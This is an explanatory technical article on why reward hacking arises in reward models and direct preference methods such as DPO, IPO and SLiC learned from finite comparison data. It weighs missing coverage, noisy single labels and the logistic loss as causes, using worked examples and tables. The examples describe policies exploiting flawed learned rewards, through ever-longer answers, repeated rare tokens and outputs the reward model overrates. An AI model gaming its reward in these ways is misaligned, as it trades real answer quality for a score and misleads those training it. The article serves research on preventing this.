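# Causes of reward hacking in reward models learned from finite preference data

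## How a reward is learned from comparisons and then exploited

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers fit the model to comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was used to train InstructGPT and many later chat assistants. Past some point in training, the score often keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or drops. Researchers call this well-known failure reward hacking or, equivalently, overoptimization. They agree that it happens but disagree about why, and their disagreement concerns details of how the score is produced.

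### From a rater's choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. In the example, a user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

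Each entry in the training data contains a prompt and two answers, and the only information about quality is which answer was preferred. Nobody can tell from this whether the correct name, the careful tone or the greater length decided the choice, or how much better the preferred answer was. Developers accept such limited information because picking the better of two answers takes a person far less effort than writing an ideal one.

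Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how quality produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which is mathematically equivalent to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each response has a reward r, and the chance that response a beats response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

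Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If a's reward exceeds b's by 1, then a wins with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, an answer that wins 80% of the time must have a reward about 1.39 higher than the other's, and no finite difference makes an answer win every time. The probabilities represent disagreement among people. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the chance that a beats b as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a.

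The r in this formula is the true reward, the quality that the raters' comparisons ought to reflect. Nobody observes it outside simulations. The reward model is an attempt to recover it, and developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

Since only differences in reward enter the formula, comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. This ambiguity is harmless, because two reward functions that differ only by such a shift lead to the same best policy, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

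### The reward gap and three losses

Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The probability of each choice depends only on the reward gap, which is the learned reward of the winning answer minus that of the losing answer. The gap is positive when the reward model ranks the pair as the rater did. The probability of the observed choice is σ(gap), and maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing −log σ(gap) = log(1 + exp(−gap)), the logistic loss, which many authors call cross-entropy.

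Other functions of the gap can be used instead. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat fitting a reward as ordinary classification, where the task is to predict which of two answers won. They match three long-established classification losses to the existing methods DPO, IPO and SLiC. These methods have no separate reward model and compute the gap from the probabilities that the language model itself gives to the two answers.

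| Loss | Formula | Methods | Gap −1 | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−gap)) | ordinary reward models, DPO | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Squared | (gap − 1)² | IPO | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − gap) | SLiC | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logistic, squared and hinge losses are all higher for a pair in the wrong order than for a tie, but they differ when the order is right. At a gap of 3, the logistic loss is small, and a wider gap would lower it further. The squared loss at that gap is as high as it is for a pair in the wrong order by 1. The hinge loss is zero for any gap of 1 or more.

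### From a score to a policy

A policy, in this setting, is a language model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They could simply push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. In practice they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

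maximize: average of r(y) over responses y from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the answers.

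The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. If we call this policy π* and write the reward in terms of it, the objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The best policy reweights each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β). Smaller values of β make the reweighting stronger. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

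By the same arithmetic, a single error in the reward model can determine almost all of the best policy's output when β is small. Suppose that all the ordinary answers to a prompt have a learned reward of 0, and that one odd answer, which the reference policy produces once in a million tries, has a learned reward of 2 by mistake. At β = 1, the odd answer's probability rises about sevenfold, to roughly seven in a million. At β = 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of roughly 485 million, and the best policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time.

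Developers cannot compute the solution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. They approximate it with reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly towards the answers with high scores. As this cycle repeats, the reward model keeps having to score new text that no rater has compared with anything.

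### The policy as its own reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, turns the closed-form solution around. If the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), then one can solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

The awkward constant Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of the losing answer from that of the winner. The gap then contains nothing except the probabilities that two language models give to two known texts:

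gap = β · log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β · log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))

Rafailov and colleagues put this gap into the logistic loss and train the policy on it directly, without training a separate reward model or generating new answers during training. The quantity β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is called the implicit reward. An explicit reward is the output of a separately trained reward model.

Large changes in probability can produce small differences in implicit reward. If training makes the winning answer three times as likely as it was under the reference policy and the losing answer half as likely, the reward gap at β = 0.1 is 0.18, which corresponds to a win rate of only 54% under Bradley-Terry. A gap of 1 would require the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of 22,000, as in the earlier example.

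Rafailov and colleagues show that every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the implicit form, so in principle the implicit form is no less general. Tang and colleagues extend the correspondence beyond the logistic loss, proving that the policy that minimizes a given loss is also the best KL-regularized policy for the reward function that minimizes the same loss. This equivalence holds at the exact optimum, however, which real training does not reach. PPO and DPO also train on different text, since PPO uses what the current policy writes and DPO uses only the answers in the dataset, which may come from other models.

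IPO and SLiC first appeared in other notation, and the original SLiC loss also differs in substance. IPO, short for identity preference optimization, comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives its loss as the squared distance between the difference in log ratios and a target of 1/(2τ). With β = 2τ, this equals the squared loss in the table up to a constant factor. For SLiC, or sequence likelihood calibration, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge to the plain log probabilities of the two answers, without a reference policy. It adds a second term that raises the likelihood of a chosen target text to keep the model near its starting point. Later work mostly keeps the hinge, drops the second term and includes the reference policy in the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents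 SLiC in that form, as a single setting in the DPO trainer of TRL, a widely used open-source library. An experiment labelled "SLiC" may therefore test only the hinge loss.

### Learned reward up, true reward down

Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. In simulations with separately trained reward models, Gao and colleagues measured true reward rising and then falling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) find that DPO and related methods deteriorate in much the same way, although they acknowledge that reward hacking is less well defined for these methods because they have no separate reward to track.

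The standard example of exploitation is responses that keep getting longer. Rafailov and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues that language models under DPO training kept producing longer responses even after the share of comparisons they won had stopped improving. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with the hinge loss. When they trained directly on human comparisons of summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without leveling off. They suspected that this happened because other models had written the summaries in the data. Training was stable when they instead sampled summaries from their own model and had a learned ranking model choose the winners.

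Growth in length alone does not prove reward hacking, though. In that stable version the summaries also grew, from about 24 words to about 38, and human raters comparing them with three alternatives picked them as best 73% of the time. The problem in the DPO example is that length kept growing after the gains had ended.

Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds cruder cases, such as models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. He also separates overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, he argues, the policy does get better at earning the learned reward, but that reward was never quite the right measure. The distinction is useful for the policy, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary failure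 to generalize in the reward model, which may be accurate on the kinds of answers that raters compared and wrong elsewhere.

### What a finite dataset leaves out

There are far more possible answers than any dataset can contain. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different sequences of 100 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but even with only two sensible continuations at each step, a single prompt would have about 10^30 sensible answers. The summarization data that Zhao and colleagues used contain 64,000 comparisons, so they include at most 128,000 different summaries across all prompts.

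Hardly any answer that a policy writes will appear word for word in the data, so a reward model has to generalize. In the simple version that Liu and colleagues describe, the underlying language model converts a prompt and response into a few thousand numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training on a comparison between two answers changes the weights, which changes the scores of all the answers that share those features. An answer's absence from the data therefore need not matter if the data contain enough similar answers.

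Coverage is how well the responses in the comparison data represent those a particular policy may produce. Comparisons between answers from the reference policy cover that policy well but may cover the trained policy badly, because optimization shifts probability towards high-scoring answers, which Liu and colleagues note may have been rare or absent in the data. Researchers call coverage partial when the data represent some policies well, perhaps including a good one, but not all.

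Tests on held-out comparisons may not reveal the problem. The reward model of Zhao and colleagues agreed with the raters on 71% of held-out comparisons, but those pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs. Optimization also favors answers whose rewards are overestimated. If 1,000 answers have the same true reward, and their learned rewards differ from it by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the errors nearly cancel across all the answers. But the highest learned reward will exceed the true reward by about 3 on average, and the policy moves toward the answer that received it.

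Some responses never appear in any comparison, and this shortage needs a different remedy from a shortage of labels on pairs already compared. If a reward model scored every answer independently, and no chain of comparisons linked two groups of answers to the same prompt, all the scores in one group could shift together relative to the other without changing the fit to the data. Real reward models tie scores together through shared features, so an unseen answer does get a definite score, but that score is based on its resemblance to other answers rather than on anyone's judgment of it. More labels on the old pairs may do little to correct the score, so somebody has to compare new kinds of answers.

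Other responses appear in the data, but only once or a handful of times, so their labels can mislead by chance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair in which 80% of people would prefer the first answer. Three independent labels have a 51% chance of all favouring it, and five have a 33% chance, so a clear but limited preference can easily look unanimous. A single label always looks unanimous, and one time in five it favours the answer most people like less. Collecting more labels on the same pair fixes this.

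Explanations of reward hacking differ. One is that data is missing. The learned reward is unreliable where raters compared little or nothing, and optimization leads to exactly those places. Another is that the logistic loss is at fault, because it keeps pushing the reward gap wider when the few labels for a comparison are unanimous. If so, a squared or hinge loss should behave better on the same data. The labels themselves may also be wrong, for instance because raters favour long answers, in which case neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a different loss would remove the error. Lambert calls it an open question which errors in the training process produce the failures.

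## The case that missing data are the cause

Each comparison constrains only the difference in learned reward between the two answers the rater saw. According to the coverage view, this is enough to explain reward hacking, because the data don't determine the rewards of answers that nobody compared, and the rewards of answers compared only once depend on chance. If this is right, the choice of loss would matter little, since the logistic, squared and hinge losses are all functions of the same differences.

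### Answers that nobody compared

Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to make the first half of this argument in their study of overoptimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They adapt a construction from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about robot control tasks.

Each comparison becomes a row with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. The entry is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other response. Stacking these rows gives a matrix Q. The policy becomes a vector v whose entry for each response y is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Multiplying a row of Q by v subtracts the loser's entry in v from the winner's, so the reward gaps are β · Qv. The training loss sums a function g of these gaps, where g may be logistic, squared or hinge.

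Adding any vector u for which Qu = 0 to v leaves every gap unchanged, because Q(v + u) = Qv. The loss is therefore unchanged too, whatever g is. These vectors form the null space of Q. Comparisons can fix at most one independent direction per row, and the summarization data that Rafailov and colleagues used have 92,000 rows. The number of columns has hundreds of digits even for short answers, so nearly every direction is left undetermined.

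The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must still add up to 1. If u lowers the log probabilities of two compared answers by the same amount, the gap between them does not change, and the freed probability can go to an answer outside the data without affecting the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen answers if every prompt has some response missing from the data and the null space contains a change to the compared answers. The second condition always holds. Each row contains one +1 and one −1, so an equal shift of all the compared answers is in the null space. Rafailov and colleagues regard this condition as the harder one and suggest conflicting labels as a way to meet it, but those labels matter because, without them, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens and has no minimum at any finite gap.

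Their example has one prompt and three responses. One rater prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody compares y3 with anything. If the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the two labels have gaps of g and −g, where g = β · log(π(y1)/π(y2)). The total losses are:

- logistic: log(1 + exp(−g)) + log(1 + exp(g)), lowest at g = 0
- squared: (g − 1)² + (−g − 1)² = 2g² + 2, also lowest at g = 0
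- hinge: max(0, 1 − g) + max(0, 1 + g), which equals 2 for every g from −1 to 1 and is higher outside that range

The probability of y3 appears in none of them. At β = 1, some possible policies compare as follows.

| Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | g | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 |
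| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 2.96 | 2 |

Rafailov and colleagues contrast the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which both minimize the DPO loss. The second is strictly a limit, since log 0 is undefined, but the table's third row shows that a policy can come arbitrarily close to it. In this example, the squared loss has the same minima as the logistic loss. The hinge loss has more, because it also does not fully determine the balance between y1 and y2.

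If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability, the policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which Hejna and colleagues use, gives y3 an implicit reward that is β · log 8, or about 2.1β, higher than that of the other two, although nobody judged y3. A separately trained reward model can also give y3 any score, since that score never enters the loss, but a second stage of training then applies the KL penalty to the policy explicitly. With DPO, minimizing the loss produces the policy directly, so the policy is also undetermined wherever the comparisons don't determine the reward.

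This proves that bad minima exist, but training may never reach them. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, raise this objection to an earlier proof of DPO's failure, which relied on changes to parameters that receive no data. The objection applies here too. Suppose that each response has its own adjustable score and that its probability is proportional to exp(score). The normalizing constant cancels from the difference between the log-probabilities of y1 and y2, so training on that pair never changes the score of y3. In the example above, a policy that starts at the reference policy is already at a minimum, so training doesn't move it. Lowering the loss moves probability to y3 only if y3 shares parameters with the responses in the data, as it does in a neural network.

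Rafailov and colleagues ran a small experiment on a tree in which a policy chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, much as a language model chooses one token after another. This gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a recurrent neural network on three of the sequences, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single comparison between two of those three. With each loss, and with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, concentrating on a few of them. The probability of the compared sequences, including the preferred one, could fall sharply.

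The results varied between runs. In one DPO run the winning sequence kept much of its probability, and three repetitions also gave noisy curves. The experimenters deliberately chose an extreme case, a single comparison, to exaggerate the shortage of data. Still, the experiment shows that an endlessly widening gap, which only the logistic loss encourages, cannot be the whole explanation. A gap of 1 already minimizes both the squared and the hinge loss, and the policy could have produced it by making the losing sequence rarer, but it still moved to unseen sequences.

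Giving probability to unseen answers is not harmful in itself, however. The average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers from the reference policy is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the winning answers before preference training, so those answers resemble its own output. Their average log probability then has to fall as soon as the policy changes, and other answers must gain the probability they lose. Some of those other answers may be better than anything in the data, and Rafailov and colleagues accept that reaching the best policy may take a little extrapolation. Because of the null space, the comparisons don't distinguish useful extrapolation from harmful extrapolation.

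### Answers compared only once

Rashidinejad and Tian consider answers that do appear in the data, but so rarely that chance determines how good they look. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a poor answer looks good by chance and the policy moves towards it. In Type II, a good answer looks poor by chance and the policy moves away from it, so training makes an initially good model worse. They prove that common methods suffer from both types. Their proof uses a three-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner must choose among three options, here responses A, B and C to one prompt.

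The policy gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(score), so no response can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another. The true rewards also lie between 0 and 1. The dataset has N comparisons. Each is between responses A and B with probability 1 − 1/N and between A and C with probability 1/N, so C appears in one comparison on average.

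For Type I, A has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The chance that C takes part in exactly one comparison is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is at least 1/e, or 37%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C then beats A with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The chance that the data on C consist of a single win over the best answer is therefore at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%.

The proof supplies the correct scores for A and B, so the learner only has to find c, the score of C. The reference policy gives all three responses equal probability. Under DPO, the gap for the unlucky label is β(c − 1). The loss falls as c rises, so the learner sets c to 1, the highest value allowed, and C becomes as likely as A. The best policy in the class gives A a probability of 0.576, which is also its average true reward. The learned policy's average true reward is 0.422, which is 0.154 lower. IPO also sets c to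 1, because its squared loss is smallest at a positive gap in favour of C, which would require c above 1.

The general result is that DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy) each have at least a 10% probability of a loss greater than 0.15, at every strength of regularization. Raising β, which makes DPO's KL penalty heavier, therefore does not eliminate the risk.

For Type II, C is the good answer, with a true reward of 1, and A and B have 0. The reference policy is already the best one available and produces C with probability 0.576. The data follow the same scheme, but C loses its only comparison with A. DPO lowers the score of C to 0 at every β, which makes all three answers equally likely and reduces true reward by 0.243 to one third. IPO lowers the score of C to 1 − 1/(2τ) or 0, whichever is larger, where τ is IPO's regularization strength. For τ up to 0.5, the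 loss is the same as under DPO. At τ = 1 it is 0.124, and it shrinks as τ grows. This is why the proposition gives a loss of more than 0.1 and restricts IPO to values of τ up to 1.

Neither proposition covers the hinge loss, but the same calculation is easy to repeat for it. In the Type I problem, the gap for the unlucky label can never exceed 0, and the hinge loss still falls as the gap increases up to that point, so C again ends with a score of 1. In the Type II problem, C's score falls to 0 for any β up to 1. For larger β, the hinge loss reaches zero before C's score does, so training can stop while the score is still above 0.

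The 10% figure does not shrink as N grows, because the construction makes C rarer as the dataset gets larger. If C kept a fixed share of the comparisons, its record would become reliable as N grew and the problem would disappear. Preference datasets are arguably closer to the construction, since a larger one usually adds new prompts and answers rather than repeated votes on old pairs. Rashidinejad and Tian also point out that their rewards are bounded and that the probability of failure stays constant, whereas some earlier proofs needed unbounded rewards or events that become vanishingly rare.

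### Why maximizing makes noise worse

A 27% chance of a misleading label may be tolerable for a single bad answer, but a policy under optimization has many bad answers to choose from. Suppose that ten bad responses to a prompt are each compared once with the same good response, whose true reward is higher by 1. Each bad response loses with probability 0.731, so the chance that all ten lose is 0.731^10, or about 4%. The chance that at least one of them wins is therefore about 96%.

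Repeated labels help, but slowly. With five independent labels per pair, a given bad response wins the majority 12% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten wins is still 74%. With 25 labels per pair, the chance of at least one win falls to about 6%, but this requires 250 labels for one prompt.

Extending the calculation to the policy shows that noise alone can cause reward hacking. Suppose the good response has a true reward of 1, the ten bad responses each have a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives all eleven the same probability. On average, 2.7 of the bad responses win their comparison, so this example uses three. If each response has its own learned reward, minimizing the squared loss fits the data perfectly, placing the three winning bad responses 1 above the good one and the other seven 1 below it. With the good response's learned reward set to 0, the best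 KL-regularized policy gives these results.

| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.36 | 0.091 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.085 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

The learned reward rises at each step and the true reward falls. This happens even though raters labelled honestly and agreed with the true reward as often as Bradley-Terry predicts, and the loss did not push any gap beyond 1. With gentle optimization the policy is only slightly worse than the reference policy, but with strong optimization it almost never gives the good answer, because nearly all the probability has moved to the three lucky responses.

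Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection can affect DPO even though it never samples from the policy during training. Building on earlier work, they interpret a language model's raw score for each possible next token as an estimate of the eventual reward, scaled by β. The value of an unfinished answer is then β · log of the sum of exp(estimate/β) over all possible next tokens. When β is small, this is close to the highest estimate, which may belong to a token that never followed such text in the data. Overestimating one token therefore raises the value of the unfinished answers that lead to it. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of DPO's equations and do not isolate the effect in an experiment.

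### Two definitions of coverage

The simplest formal measure of coverage compares how often a policy π produces a response with how often the response occurs in the data. Writing μ(y) for the response's share of the data, the density ratio is:

C_density = largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses y

The reference policy has a ratio of 1 if the comparisons come from it. In the earlier example, the odd answer rose from one in a million outputs to more than 99% of them, so the trained policy has a ratio of almost a million. The ratio is infinite if π can produce even one response that is missing from the data, so no real dataset covers any language model by this standard.

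A weaker definition asks how much the missing answers matter for the reward. It comes from Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Rashidinejad and Tian adopt it. For a candidate reward function r and two responses, let the error be the true gap minus the gap according to r:

error(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

Here r* is the true reward. The coverage coefficient for a target policy π and a baseline policy is then:

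C = largest value, over all candidate r, of (average error with y from π and y′ from the baseline) / √(average squared error over pairs in the data)

If the largest value is negative, C is set to 0. The baseline is needed because comparisons never determine absolute rewards. The coefficient is small when every candidate that is nearly right about the compared pairs is also nearly right about the target policy, even if that policy's answers never occur in the data.

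A reward with one numerical feature illustrates the difference. Suppose the true reward is a weight times the feature, and the learner estimates the weight. If the two answers in every comparison differ by 1 in the feature, and the target policy's answers exceed the baseline's by 3, an error in the weight changes the reward difference between the policies three times as much as it changes the differences in the data. C is therefore 3, although the density ratio may be infinite. If the reward also has a second feature, on which the compared answers never differ, a candidate reward can have the wrong weight for that feature and still fit every comparison. C is then infinite if the target policy's answers differ from the baseline's on that feature. Under this definition, a dataset has good coverage only if its comparisons vary every feature that the trained policy will vary.

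Zhan and colleagues show that C is at most the square root of the density ratio when the baseline is the distribution that supplied one side of the comparisons, and that it can reach this bound if the learner allows every conceivable reward function. For a method that is deliberately pessimistic where data are sparse, they prove that the number of comparisons needed to come within a given distance of the target policy grows with C², so a C of 3 requires nine times as many comparisons as a C of 1. Their guarantee also worsens when true rewards span a wide range, because raters then choose the same answer almost every time, and their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

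Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which are the strongest theoretical support for the coverage view because they hold for any method. Even when the density ratio of the best policy is at most C, there are problems in which every method loses true reward on the order of the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/N), where N is the number of comparisons. Good coverage of individual tokens is not enough. If a policy is never more than twice as likely as the data to choose any particular token, its density ratio for whole answers of 100 tokens can still reach 2^100, or about 10^30. Zhan and colleagues construct problems where the data satisfy only the token-level condition and the loss of true reward does not shrink however many comparisons there are.

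These bounds describe the worst case over a broad set of problems when nothing else is known about the reward. Zhan and colleagues say that further assumptions about the reward's structure could relax the bounds.

### Whether neural networks fill the gap

A natural objection is that a neural network provides such structure. In the null-space argument, every response has its own entry, and in the calculation with ten bad responses, each has its own reward. But a real reward model scores answers that share features. If it has 4,000 fixed features, 92,000 comparisons may well determine all the weights, and therefore the score of every possible answer.

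Sharing also protects against unlucky labels. Suppose the ten bad responses have the same fault and the model represents it as one feature. All ten labels are then evidence about that feature. The chance that a majority of them favor the faulty responses is about 3%, compared with a 96% chance that at least one faulty response wins its own comparison. Treating each response separately can therefore greatly overstate the problem.

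How much they overstate it depends on whether real models share information in the right way. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and logistic loss. They measured how often each ranked pairs correctly on held-out data, paraphrased and translated versions of that data, and mathematics and code. The implicit rewards were less accurate on paraphrases and translations, and often on the original held-out data, but they were as accurate or more accurate on mathematics and code.

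Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two rewards are computed. An explicit reward model applies its weights to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so a label that changes one answer's score changes the other's in the same direction. An implicit reward is a sum of log probabilities for particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

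They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models perform worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new examples, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not produce any correct routes.

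So the objection weakens the coverage argument more for separately trained reward models than for DPO, whose implicit reward behaves more like a table with separate entries for different wordings. The result also complicates the coverage view, because the two kinds of model had the same missing data but made different errors on unseen answers. Missing data therefore make errors possible but don't determine which ones occur.

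The objection requires reward models to generalize better than surveys of the field suggest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that accuracy is highly sensitive to which language model wrote the answers. In one experiment it cites, a reward model was right 72.3% of the time when both prompts and answers resembled its training data. In another, the accuracy of implicit rewards dropped by up to 7% on answers from a different model. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to labels that give only one verdict on a whole answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's answers.

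The lowest recent score comes from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which gave reward models four answers written in distinct styles for each prompt and tested whether they could pick the one that suited a particular user's preference. The best of 24 current models chose correctly 49.27% of the time. This shows that reward models adapt poorly to different tastes, but it is weaker evidence about how they judge unseen answers, because a model could judge those well by one common standard and still fail this test.

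None of these studies settles how much reward hacking comes from missing data, because they measure accuracy averaged over a fixed set of answers. In the example with three lucky responses, the reward model ranked seven of the ten pairs correctly (70%, close to the 72.3% in the survey). Under strong optimization, the policy still produced almost nothing but the three answers that the model had ranked wrongly.

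## The case that the logistic loss is the cause

In the example with three lucky responses, the squared loss placed each of them exactly 1 above the good response. The logistic loss would have placed them infinitely far above it, because no other label limits the gap. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, identify this as the root cause of reward hacking. They argue that the logistic loss is inadequate for long-tailed data, in which some responses appear in many comparisons and others in only one or two. They give the same explanation for a second problem, first noticed in the work on InstructGPT, where a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can start to rise after a single epoch (one pass through the training data).

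### One unlucky label in a thousand

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. A should beat B about 731 times and lose about 269 times, and the logistic loss on those comparisons is smallest at a reward gap of log(731/269), or 1.00, which matches the true gap. The single comparison between A and C has no opposing label to balance it, so the loss keeps falling as the winner's reward rises further above the loser's. The fitted gap is therefore infinite whichever response wins, although the true gap is 1. C wins with probability 0.27, and a policy that simply maximizes the learned reward then gives C every time and earns a true reward of 0.

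Statisticians knew about such infinite estimates long before language models. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) starts from a condition that Ford published in 1957. The fitted rewards are all finite only if the items can't be divided into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. In the example, the items can be divided this way, with C in one group and A and B in the other. The two responses to any prompt with a single labelled pair can be too.

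Butler and Whelan also separate infinite gaps from undetermined ones by following chains of wins. If one chain leads from the first item to the second and another leads back, the gap between them is finite. If chains lead in only one direction, the gap is infinite. If there is no chain in either direction, the data don't determine the gap. The coverage argument about answers that nobody compared concerns the undetermined gaps, while Zhu and colleagues address the infinite ones.

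More labels on the same pairs make one-sided records rare. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that the chance of at least one compared pair having a one-sided record is at most k(k − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))^L for k items with at least L comparisons per pair, where κ is the largest ratio between two items' values of exp(reward). For the three responses above, κ is e, so this bound is 26% with 10 comparisons per pair and about 1% with 20.

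Zhu and colleagues accept that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones if each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the dataset grows. Their Theorem 2.2 therefore uses the same data scheme as Rashidinejad and Tian's Type I problem, in which C appears in one comparison on average, however large the number of comparisons, n. For any n above 500, C's only comparison is a win over A with probability at least 0.09, and the fitted reward's average loss on new comparisons then exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount. By Corollary 2.3, also with probability at least 0.09, a policy that picks the highest learned reward with no KL penalty falls short of the best policy by at least 1, which is the whole range of the true reward. They note that with more responses, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can approach 1.

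Both results describe a reward model that has fully minimized its loss, and this condition matters a good deal for the theorem. Comparisons between A and C are as rare in new data as in the old, so a wrong gap between their rewards adds only about 0.73 · gap/n to the average loss. With n = 1,000, the gap would have to reach about 1,370 to raise the average loss by 1.

The corollary, however, holds even when the gap is small. Without a KL penalty, the policy outputs C if C's learned reward is even slightly higher than A's, and a squared or hinge loss can also produce that ranking from the same label. An infinite gap does extra harm only when a KL penalty would otherwise have limited the damage.

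### How a growing gap defeats the KL penalty

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, so its average true reward is 0.333. Suppose also that the learned rewards of A and B are correct, at 1 and 0, and that the learned reward of C exceeds A's by a gap that grows during training. The optimal KL-regularized policy then has the following average true reward.

| Learned gap of C over A | β = 1 | β = 10 |
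|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.576 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.216 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.00005 |

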